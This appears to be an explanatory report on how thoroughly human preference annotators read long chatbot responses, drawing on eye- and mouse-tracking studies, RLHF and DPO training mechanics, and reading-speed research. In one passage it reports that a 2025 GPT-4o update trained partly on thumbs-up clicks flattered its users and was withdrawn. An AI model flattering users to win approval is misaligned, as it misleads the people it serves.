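# How much of a long response do preference annotators read?

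## What does a preference annotator do, and what is the label used for?

A preference annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these choices and train language models on them. They need the choices because pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a model that only continues text in the style of its training documents. A later stage, post-training, turns that model into an assistant. Most providers rely heavily on human comparisons for post-training and disclose little about the process, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

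The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer gathers comparisons, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them by scoring responses, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture what people want from a response. Somebody still has to judge explanations, advice and stories.

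Every step after the annotator's click treats the choice as a judgment of two complete responses, but developers seldom record whether the annotator read both in full. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse movements to track annotators' reading, which no earlier study they knew of had analysed.

### The task on the screen

In an invented preference pair, the prompt asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Response 1 begins with the right amount of white vinegar and five clear steps. But its last paragraph suggests adding a splash of bleach for stubborn deposits, which is dangerous because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. Response 2 describes the same vinegar method in one plain paragraph and ends with a reminder to rinse the kettle twice.

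In the simplest version of the task, the annotator sees the prompt and both responses and picks one. De Langis and colleagues' annotators chose the more helpful response, then ticked a reason from a short list ("More Accurate", "More Concise" and so on). Annotators on commercial projects do more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected just over 40,000 pairs. Annotators used a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero and a separate option for "neither response is valid", and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model. The average response was 1,695 characters long and the conversation before it 2,638, so each pair with its conversation came to about 6,000 characters, or very roughly a thousand words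 of English.

Three to five annotators scored each pair independently, and NVIDIA combined their scores into one label. It kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. NVIDIA included pairs with a label of zero in the published data, but it did not use them to train the reward model. Wang and colleagues say they dropped pairs with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or annotators may have missed something important.

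The merging rule can discard the scores of careful readers as outliers. In the kettle example, suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 3 and 3, and the two who gave 3 are the ones who noticed the bleach. The rule keeps the three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1, and their average rounds to −2, so the label is "Response 1 is better". The HelpSteer3 data doesn't show how often this happens, and in most cases an outlying vote is probably a bad vote. But because it can happen, agreement among annotators doesn't prove that they read to the end.

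### Who annotates

Some annotators are crowd workers who take on small tasks through a website. De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 of them on the research platform Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. NVIDIA used two contractors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, which together supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. People with a relevant degree annotated the science questions, and people who had worked as software engineers annotated the code.

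The leading laboratories still pay people for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers do for the company through data work platforms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure, records that the company gets human-generated data from internal teams and outside vendors. The report gives Anthropic no credit for disclosing who the vendors are, what instructions the workers get or what they earn.

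A better-paid tier has developed alongside the crowd platforms. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages about $130 each. That money pays for training data in general, including preference labels. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this tier as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

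Chatbot users also supply judgements, unpaid. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company looks at users' choices between side-by-side responses when it tests a new model before release. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal in training. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The clicks were one suspected cause of the flattery. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing several, and no instruction requires users to finish reading before they click.

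AI judges, though, now produce most of the labels in some of the largest open datasets. An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses. Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. In the first stage, human annotators labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and AI judges labelled more pairs after being given similar human-labelled examples. That stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage produced tens of millions and involved no human labelling.

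Other projects use AI models for some or all of the annotation. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI judge grades each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. The stated aim is to cut costs and allow controlled comparisons, not to replace human judgement altogether. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) has several models vote on which of two stories is better and keeps only the pairs on which they largely agree. For research reports, which are long and slow to read, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses AI judges with expert-verified grading criteria. Annotators who have or are pursuing doctorates then discard the cases where their own assessment differs completely from the AI's.

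So human reading matters in two ways. It decides some labels directly, and it decides the gold examples and checks that steer the AI judges. An AI judge processes every word of its input, but if the human examples in its prompt rest on half-read responses, their habits may pass into the labels it produces. (Whether AI judges themselves favour openings is a separate empirical matter.)

### From label to training

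The recorded choice is now a label: Response 1 chosen, Response 2 rejected. To learn from it, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives Response 1 a score of 2.0 and Response 2 a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability that an annotator picks Response 1 is 1/1.22, or 82 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82 per cent.

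A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, or score, for a prompt and response. Training adjusts its parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response that annotators chose. In the kettle case, the penalty is 0.20. If the label had gone to Response 2, the same scores would have produced a penalty of 1.70, and training would have pushed the score of Response 2 up and that of Response 1 down about four and a half times as strongly as it does the opposite with the current label. Over many thousands of pairs, these adjustments shape the scores the model gives to responses that no annotator has seen.

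*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls preference data a "proxy signal" because nobody can write an exact formula for what people want. In RLHF, the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In practice, the reward model may be one of several signals. OpenAI says it combines signals for correctness, safety, helpfulness and what users like.

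Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the chosen and the rejected response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the sentence about bleach counts towards the total just as the five good steps do.

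### What a label leaves out

A label covers the whole response and does not record which part decided the annotator's choice. Three annotators might all choose Response 1 for different reasons. One might stop reading after the five steps and never reach the tip about bleach. Another might read the tip without knowing that it is dangerous. A third might see the danger but consider it a small flaw in a much clearer answer. These failures have different remedies (more time, more expertise and better instructions, respectively), but they all produce the same label. In each case, the reward model receives the full text of Response 1, including the bleach tip, as the better answer.

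The written justifications that NVIDIA collects could help distinguish such cases, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't use them. It doesn't use the strength of a preference either, unless the developer modifies the formula. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that a two-way choice obscures differences between annotators, even when the dataset keeps every individual vote, and that separate ratings preserve more of those differences.

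Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF assumes three things: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and merging votes recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Researchers have mostly debated the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, because decades of survey research show that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. They grant that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably do rest on stable preferences. The difference in quality in the kettle pair is clear only to someone who reads the last paragraph and knows some chemistry, so partial reading is a problem even when the annotator's preferences are sound.

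### What counts as reading

Coverage is the share of a text's words that a reader's eye or cursor rested on long enough to count as reading. De Langis and colleagues set the threshold at 160 milliseconds. Their screen blurred all the text except a small window around the cursor, so annotators had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The software logged how long the cursor stayed on each word.

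Eyes move along a line in jumps, and even careful readers pass over many words without looking directly at them. The usual estimate is that readers skip about one word in three on a first pass, as *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2* notes. *The PSR corpus*, a collection of eye movements from people reading Persian sentences, puts the figure at 23 per cent. Readers skip short, common and predictable words most, and *Fixation positions after skipping saccades* (Krügel, Vitu and Engbert, 2012) identifies length as the most important factor. It is doubtful that readers skip grammatical words such as "the" because they are grammatical. *Time for a Change* (Jaeger and Boye, 2026) discusses a large eye-tracking study by Staub that controlled for length, frequency and predictability and found no extra skipping of such words, although Jaeger and Boye's own reanalysis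 suggests that readers look at some of them for less time.

On these figures, attentive first-pass reading gives a coverage of about 67 to 77 per cent. The range doesn't carry over exactly to mouse tracking, which records the cursor rather than the eye. But since even attentive reading falls short of full coverage, the 55 per cent average that de Langis and colleagues recorded for responses can't mean that annotators ignored the other 45 per cent.

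Skimming means reading faster than normal and skipping some of the text. Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, cite early experiments by Just and Carpenter in which skimmers went about two and a half times as fast as normal readers and looked directly at fewer words. Skimmers understand less, but they mainly miss unimportant information, which suggests that they have some skill in choosing what to skip. Skimming may be enough for many preference pairs, since one response is often plainly worse. The kettle pair is harder to judge by skimming because the sentence that matters most is a closing tip, and nothing about how it looks marks it as important.

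An average also doesn't show where the skipped words are. Two annotators might each rest their eyes on 120 words of a 200-word response, for a coverage of 60 per cent. One might move quickly but evenly through the whole response, while the other reads the first 160 words with ordinary care and none of the last 40. If the bleach is mentioned only in those last 40 words, only the first annotator could have seen it.

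Even a complete record of what an annotator read would not show which parts affected their choice. An annotator can read a paragraph and give it no weight, or decide after the opening lines and still read the rest. To find out whether the ending mattered, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the choice changes. Finding out what the reward model learned takes a separate test, such as scoring Response 1 with and without the bleach paragraph. The score may or may not change, regardless of what the annotators did. For example, if responses with bad endings also tend to have weak openings, a reward model may learn to penalize bad endings from the labels of annotators who never read the endings.

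## How much do annotators read when their reading is recorded?

When researchers record annotators at work, the annotators' eyes or cursors rest on about half the words in each response, compared with about 67 to 77 per cent for attentive readers of ordinary prose. In the best of these recordings, the largest gaps in coverage are towards the end of a response. Most of the evidence comes from three datasets: PreferRead, OASST-ETC and IFLLM. Their responses are short by current standards, averaging about 140 words in PreferRead and about 60 in OASST-ETC.

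### How researchers record reading

A laboratory eye tracker measures where on the screen a person is looking, many times a second. Software assigns each pause of the eyes (a fixation) to the nearest word, and a word with no fixation counts as skipped. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 24 people, all with at least a master's degree. They judged responses from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The researchers chose 360 prompts whose responses fit on the screen and, for each, the two responses that OpenAssistant's annotators had ranked furthest apart. Participants saw the prompt, then saw and rated each response in turn, and then chose between the two.

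Eye trackers are expensive, and people have to come to a laboratory. Mouse tracking over blurred text is cheaper and works in a web browser. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested the technique on English texts that already had eye-tracking data, and the two methods' reading times for individual words correlated well. Participants sometimes stopped the cursor on single words, much as eyes do, and sometimes swept it along the line at a fairly constant pace, slowing down for difficult passages. Someone who sweeps may read every word without holding the cursor on each for very long.

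De Langis and colleagues built PreferRead with this technique. It has 1,000 preference pairs from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset, and three annotators judged each pair. The prompts averaged 84 words, the chosen responses 142 and the rejected responses 130. The longest response had 338 words. The researchers told annotators to read as normally as possible, to read both responses carefully, and to go back to anything they liked.

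Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people through their own webcams to build the IFLLM dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, picked a topic, asked chatbots at least three questions about it and rated the answers. They compared two responses side by side for 695 of the 1,336 questions and saw one response at a time for the other 641. The website logged their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. Workers had to scroll if a response was too long for its box.

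Webcam tracking is much less precise than laboratory tracking. The software learns to estimate gaze from a few calibration clicks, and Chang and colleagues accepted workers whose calibration reached 70 per cent accuracy. De Langis and colleagues rejected webcams for their study because the calibration is unreliable and eye movements during reading are small. IFLLM can show roughly which part of a response people looked at, but not reliably which words they read. Its workers were also closer to ordinary chatbot users than to annotators, because they chose the topics and wrote the questions themselves.

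### How many of the words they cover

In PreferRead, average coverage was 55 per cent for responses and 59 per cent for prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. In OASST-ETC, participants never fixated 51 per cent of the words, so coverage was 49 per cent. The 24 participants worked in eight groups with different prompts, and group averages ran from 46 to 52 per cent. The two datasets agree closely, considering that PreferRead recorded cursor movements, OASST-ETC recorded eye movements, and the OASST-ETC responses were less than half as long. Chang and colleagues don't give a comparable average for IFLLM, but they describe how far into a response workers looked and for how long.

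The PreferRead figure probably understates how much annotators read. With the 160-millisecond threshold, an annotator who moved steadily along the lines could read a passage and have little of it counted as read.

De Langis and colleagues also report that annotators skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones. These figures can't be based on the same rule as coverage. If an annotator covers 55 per cent of a 136-word response, about 61 words fall short of the threshold, roughly three times the first figure and four times the second. The figures don't fit as percentages either, because the share of words skipped would have to be about 45 per cent.

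The most likely explanation is that "skipped" words are only those the cursor never touched, while coverage also excludes words the cursor crossed too quickly. This is an inference, because De Langis and colleagues define coverage but not skipping. Their plot of skipping by position supports it. Annotators rarely skipped words near the start of a response, which would be impossible if every "a" and "the" that the cursor crossed in a tenth of a second counted as skipped.

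If this is right, and the figures are word counts as the text states, the cursor touched about 83 per cent of the words in the average rejected response and 89 per cent in the average chosen one. If the figures are percentages, the shares are 78 and 84 per cent. Either way, annotators uncovered roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the text and dwelt on 55 per cent. The share they read should lie between those two levels.

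Participants may have looked briefly at some of the words that OASST-ETC counts as skipped. The eye tracker took 60 readings a second, or one every 17 milliseconds, so it timed short fixations coarsely. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also discarded the first fixation on each response, because participants usually began by looking at a cross in the middle of the screen.

Neither dataset includes a control group that read the same responses without judging them, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 50 per cent and the usual 67 to 77 per cent comes from annotation and how much from the equipment. *ZuCo 2.0* (Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison earlier, for a different kind of annotation. In alternating blocks, 18 native English speakers either read Wikipedia sentences for comprehension or decided whether each sentence mentioned a particular relation, such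 as who founded a company.

The same people skipped more words when they were annotating. They spent 4.81 seconds on each sentence, compared with 5.84 seconds in normal reading, even though the annotation sentences were slightly longer. That is about 226 milliseconds a word instead of 298, or a quarter less. Five of the 18 took longer per sentence when annotating. Even so, 92 per cent of the annotators' answers were correct. Unlike judging which of two responses is better, though, deciding whether a sentence mentions a founder can take only one phrase. The experiment shows that people adjust their reading to the question they have to answer, but not how much they adjust it for preference judgements.

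A small mouse-tracking study adds weak evidence that annotators read faster than people who expect a test. In *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, Popescu and Nisioi (2025) asked five people a comprehension question after every sentence. Their average times ranged from 436 to 604 milliseconds a word, while PreferRead's annotators averaged between 315 and 338. The evidence is weak because the languages and texts differ, and the two teams may not have averaged over words in the same way.

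### Where the gaps fall

In PreferRead, skipping is rare at the start of a response and becomes more common as the response goes on, especially in rejected responses. De Langis and colleagues conclude that annotators often decide before they have finished reading, but they don't give the share of trials in which this happened. An average of 22 untouched words could mean that nearly everyone skipped the last sentence or two, or that most annotators finished while a few gave up halfway. In either case, some annotators would miss the bleach tip in the last paragraph of the kettle response.

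ZuCo 2.0 shows in more detail where readers stop, but only within single sentences. In the example Hollenstein and colleagues plot, readers looked at words right up to the end of the sentence in normal reading, but when annotating they stopped after the words that settled the answer.

The IFLLM workers also gave more attention to early text, and the effect depended on response length. With short responses, workers reached the end quickly and then reread the text. With longer ones, they moved more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in the mouse and gaze records, which is reassuring because webcam data is noisy, but the two records aren't fully independent because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking.

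Spending more time on early text doesn't mean that workers skipped the later text. A worker who studies the first paragraph for a minute and reads the rest at normal speed will show heavy early attention despite reading the whole response. IFLLM therefore supports the PreferRead finding less directly than it may seem to. Its records also show some extra attention at the very end of responses. Workers may have read the conclusion carefully, but the rating questions appeared just below the response, so their eyes may have rested nearby while they answered or typed the next question.

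For short responses, gaze and mouse positions were only weakly correlated, since a worker could read the whole text without touching the mouse. They were strongly correlated for medium and long responses, because workers had to put the cursor in the box to scroll. Recording the mouse requires no special equipment, and it is most informative about reading for long responses, which are also the ones annotators are most likely to leave unfinished.

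Workers also read the response on the left of the screen faster than the one on the right. Their attention concentrated on the opening words of the right response, but in the left response it shifted towards the end of the first line and the start of the following lines. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the layout. Some of it could be measurement error. The end of a line in the left box and the start of a line in the right box are both near the middle of the screen, so webcam estimates that drifted towards the middle would produce a similar pattern.

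Reading one response more than the other doesn't necessarily change which one annotators choose. PreferRead randomly placed responses on the left or right, and its annotators showed no bias towards the first or the second. Order may matter more when the responses aren't on the screen together. In IFLLM's single-response setting, workers compared each response with the one before it, and 70 per cent of annotations favoured the newer one. Chang and colleagues call this a strong bias, but the two responses answered different questions, so some of the preference may be genuine.

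### Do people read the response they choose more fully?

In PreferRead, annotators left about six more words untouched in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. Length doesn't explain this, because rejected responses were slightly shorter on average. De Langis and colleagues counted a section as re-read if the annotator left it for another section and then returned, ignoring visits of less than a second. Annotators re-read at least one section in 54 per cent of trials. They re-read the chosen response most often, in 38.4 per cent of cases, compared with 26.1 per cent for the prompt and 25.4 per cent for the rejected response. Of those who re-read anything, 74 per cent finished on the response they chose, perhaps as a last check. Annotators were no more likely to re-read when the two responses were similar in meaning, which is surprising if re-reading is a way to make difficult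 choices.

In IFLLM, workers were also more likely to prefer a response the further they read into it, though the effect levelled off for those who had read very little or nearly everything. Chang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict workers' choices from how long they looked at each response, how far they read and other features of the gaze and mouse records. It was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for models that saw only the question and the two responses, and 53 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when prompted to judge the pairs. The responses came from capable chatbots and seldom contained obvious errors, so it was hard to predict from the text alone which one a worker would prefer.

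The mouse data contributed more to the classifier's accuracy than the gaze data. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent without the mouse data and to 63 per cent without the gaze data. Chang and colleagues also used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and an AI judge graded the results from 1 to 10. Predictions that used the mouse data but not the gaze data raised the average score by 0.35 points. Adding the gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had picked up noise from the webcams.

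Neither dataset can show which way the influence runs. People may stop reading a response because they have already decided against it, as de Langis and colleagues suppose. They may also reject a response because they stopped before its best part. A third possibility is that clear, pleasant writing makes people both read on and choose the response. The first of these is harmless if the early verdict is right, while the second puts an error into the label. (Why readers stop at all is a separate question with its own research.)

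The OASST-ETC results seem to contradict the other two. Participants spent more time on each word of the rejected responses, looked at those words more often and looked longer at them the first time. All three differences were statistically significant but small (0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations). When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept only responses that all three participants in a group had read, the differences were 0.20 to 0.26.

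Much of this conflict is only apparent. The OASST-ETC measures are averages per word, so a person could spend a long time on the words of a bad response without reading its ending. Participants also had less reason to stop early, because they had to rate each response on its own and had nothing to compare the first one with when they read it.

A bigger problem is that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the original OpenAssistant dataset, and their own participants agreed with those labels only 58 per cent of the time. In the other 42 per cent of cases, the participant preferred the "rejected" response. The comparison is therefore some evidence of how people read the kind of response that OpenAssistant's annotators ranked low, but very little evidence of how they read a response they are about to turn down.

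The low-ranked responses may simply have been harder to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) summarises research showing that readers spend longer on difficult text and skip less of it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues provide a partial check, because they ran the responses through a model that predicts reading times from the text alone. The model also predicted longer reading times for the rejected responses, by 0.12 standard deviations in total time and 0.22 in first fixations. In the smaller set that all three participants had read, the predicted differences were not statistically significant. So the wording of the responses probably accounts for part of the effect, and perhaps most of it.

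### How much annotators differ

The averages don't show how widely people differed. Chang and colleagues grouped IFLLM's gaze records by shape and found that some workers read at a steady rate to the end, some read to a certain point and then went back over what they had seen, and some barely read the response at all. This last group was still in the data after the researchers had removed workers for poor quality.

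Their quality control gives a rough idea of how common light reading was. They set two minimums for each worker: at least 0.75 of gaze records had to fall inside the response boxes, and the worker had to get at least 0.3 of the way through the responses. Of 83 workers, 39 missed at least one minimum. These workers did not necessarily read little, because a worker could also fail by looking away from the boxes too often or because the webcam misjudged where they were looking. After checking the workers' written summaries of their conversations, Chang and colleagues removed 24 people, who had done 9.4 per cent of the tasks, and so kept at least 15 workers who had missed a minimum.

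In PreferRead, most annotators re-read in some of their ten trials but not in others. Two annotators who judged the same pair also lingered on rather different words. De Langis and colleagues took the words on which each annotator had spent more than a minimal time, and divided the number that both annotators shared by the number that either had. This overlap averaged 0.16 for annotators who made the same choice and 0.13 for those who didn't. So each annotator covers a different 55 per cent. Three annotators together see more of a response than any one of them does, although this helps least at the ending, which all of them are more likely to skip.

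Agreement in PreferRead was modest. Annotators agreed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic had reported 63 per cent for the original dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. De Langis and colleagues call this fair and in line with other subjective tasks.

Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, which annotators did in about 18 per cent of trials overall. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading and frequent switching seem to be signs that a pair was hard to judge, so these results don't mean that careful reading causes disagreement.

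Coverage averaged 58 per cent among annotators who agreed and 57 per cent among those who disagreed, a gap well within chance. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of annotation. The inference is reasonable, and it fits the idea that many pairs have an obvious winner. But agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two people who both miss a bad ending can also agree. Total coverage is also a crude measure, because a word in the greeting counts as much as a word in a closing safety warning.

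### Which way the designs push the estimate

All three teams made choices that affect how much reading they recorded, and most of these make annotators look more thorough than they would be in ordinary paid work.

| Design choice | Dataset | Likely effect on the estimate of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the longest tenth of items | PreferRead | Too high |
| Told annotators to read both responses carefully | PreferRead | Too high |
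| Dropped trials with coverage under 10 per cent | PreferRead | Slightly too high |
| Ignored words under the cursor for less than 160 milliseconds | PreferRead | Too low |
| Blurred the text, which slowed reading | PreferRead | Unclear |
| Used only responses that fit on the screen | OASST-ETC | Too high |
| Let participants pass over up to 15 unfamiliar prompts | OASST-ETC | Too high |
| Timed fixations coarsely and dropped the first one | OASST-ETC | Too low |
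| Removed 24 workers after checks on viewing and summaries | IFLLM | Too high |
| Required at least 90 seconds with each topic | IFLLM | Slightly too high |

Some of these effects are small. De Langis and colleagues dropped only 1.9 per cent of trials for low coverage, and putting them back would lower the average by about one percentage point. The 90-second minimum in IFLLM covered at least three questions, so a worker could meet it by spending half a minute on each.

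The effect of the blur is harder to judge. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some of them because the small window helped them concentrate, and seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down. Better concentration would raise coverage, but if every line takes more effort, annotators have more reason to stop before the end. The blur may therefore have caused some of the skipping in PreferRead. OASST-ETC had no blur and still recorded coverage of about half, so the blur can't easily explain the low average. It could still explain part of the drop in coverage towards the end of responses, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not examine.

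Leaving out long items matters most, because those items could have shown what happens to reading as responses grow. Including them would have changed the average only slightly. If the longest tenth had gone in and annotators had covered only 30 per cent of it, the PreferRead average would have fallen from 55 to about 52 per cent. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 responses are already about twice as long on average as those in PreferRead, and none of the three datasets covers responses that run to thousands of words. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) also recorded paired comparisons, but it tracked people looking at images, so it doesn't fill the gap.

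Estimates for long responses depend heavily on how the existing figures are extended. If annotators always cover 55 per cent of a response, they would read 1,100 words of a 2,000-word one. If they instead stop after about 75 words, the amount they covered in an average PreferRead response, they would read less than 4 per cent. Both assumptions are extreme. IFLLM's workers dwelt on the early part of longer responses, which gives some reason to expect the share to fall with length but doesn't show how fast. PreferRead's published averages don't break coverage down by length, but de Langis and colleagues have released the data, which could give a first estimate for responses of 15 to 338 words.

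## Is there enough time to read a long response?

Annotators usually have enough time to read two 150-word responses. Two 500-word responses take about four minutes to read once, but some contractors have had three-minute deadlines. Two 2,000-word responses take about 17 minutes, longer than most of the time limits that Google's contractors have described.

### How long one reading takes

Brysbaert (2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. They read fiction a little faster, at an average of 260 words a minute, with most people between 200 and 320, because its words are shorter. Psychologists had long cited 300 words a minute as the normal rate, based partly on tests with very easy texts.

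These speeds give the following times, in minutes, for reading each pair once:

| Length of each response | Words in the pair | Slow reader (175 a minute) | Average reader (238) | Fast reader (300) | Skimming (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 300 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 500 words | 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 words | 4,000 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 13.3 | 8.9 |

The skimming speed comes from the psychologist Ronald Carver, who thought readers shift between five "gears", from memorising at 138 words a minute to scanning for a particular word at 650. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears beyond the difference between reading and scanning, so the last column is only a rough guide.

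The table covers only the two responses. Annotators also have to read the prompt and any earlier conversation, check facts and make a choice. A typical HelpSteer3 pair and its conversation total about a thousand words, so NVIDIA's annotators would need about four minutes to read all this before they searched for anything or wrote their justification. Those working in English as a second language would need longer.

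Looking for mistakes can also slow people down. Brysbaert describes several old reading tests in which students had to find a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute on a test with easy paragraphs and 212 on the Michigan test, which used college-level text. On the similar Minnesota test, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Some of that difference comes from harder text, and the students also spent time marking their answers. But an annotator looking for something like the bleach tip in the kettle response is doing a similar job. At 154 words a minute, a pair of 500-word responses takes six and a half minutes to read, and a pair of 2,000-word responses takes 26.

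The eye sets a rough limit on how fast people can read. Brysbaert quotes an estimate by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg that readers make about four fixations a second and see seven or eight letters clearly in each. At seven letters per fixation, that is 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words, since an average word takes up six characters including its space. People can read faster by guessing words or seeing them less clearly, but they understand less as they speed up. Brysbaert also cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

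### How long annotators take

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is one of the few studies to report how long annotators spent on texts of about 500 words. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments each judged 60 pairs of chatbot-written stories. For each pair, they saw the stories side by side and made six choices, one for each of five qualities (such as empathy and narrative complexity) and one for overall preference. They worked independently over seven days for a flat $100.

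The stories averaged about 534 words, or 1,068 a pair. The seven annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair, and the median of all 420 recorded times was 5.2 minutes. The last column below assumes that each of the six choices took five seconds, which is a guess.

| | Median time per pair | Implied speed, if all the time went on reading | Implied speed, allowing 30 seconds for the choices |
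|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest annotator | 108 seconds | 593 words a minute | 822 words a minute |
| All recorded times | 312 seconds | 205 words a minute | 227 words a minute |
| Slowest annotator | 418 seconds | 153 words a minute | 165 words a minute |

In a typical case, there was enough time to read both stories in full at an ordinary pace. The fastest annotator, whose median time per judgement was 108 seconds, almost certainly did not. Miles Tinker, who spent decades measuring reading speed, called 500 words a minute very fast even for easy material. The researchers aimed for 400 to 600 words a story, and reading even two 400-word stories in 108 seconds would require 444 words a minute, well above the usual range for fiction. About half of this annotator's judgements took less than 108 seconds.

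The researchers kept the fastest annotator's data partly because this person was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace throughout. Experience may explain some of the speed. The steady pace is weaker evidence of careful reading, because a person can also skim steadily.

The second reason was a check in which the researchers removed each annotator in turn and recalculated the results. Half the stories came from models trained to reason before answering (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1) and half from models without that training (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3), and the main result was how often annotators chose the reasoning model's story. Removing the fastest annotator changed this rate by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question, while removing some of the slower ones changed it by up to 4.1 points. An earlier version of the study, from September 2026, reported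 a change of roughly 2 to 4 points for the fastest annotator.

This check measures how unusual a person's preferences are, so it can't show whether they read the stories. With seven annotators, removing one shifts the average by a sixth of the gap between that person's rate and the group's. The group chose the reasoning model's story 55.2 per cent of the time overall, and one annotator chose it 80 per cent of the time. A sixth of that gap is 4.1 points, which matches the largest shift the researchers report. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would average 50 per cent, so removing them would shift the overall result by only about 0.9 points. Across all six questions, the expected shifts from removing them would range from about 0.3 to 2.5 points, much like those for the fastest annotator.

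Other figures suggest that the fastest annotator was not choosing at random. In the earlier version, this person preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 16 of one set of 20 pairs. Random choices would favour GPT-5 that often less than 1 per cent of the time. But GPT-5's sentences were on average six or seven words shorter than GPT-4o's, a difference that is often visible in the first paragraph, so a reader could consistently prefer one style without finishing either story.

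Three of the 60 pairs could have provided a better test, because their writing prompt was "Hide something from your reader until the very end". In one of GPT-5's responses, the last sentence reveals that the narrator is a house. Anyone who stopped early would have missed what the prompt asked for. Comparing the times for these pairs with the rest would show whether fast annotators slowed down when the ending mattered, although a slower time would not prove that they reached it.

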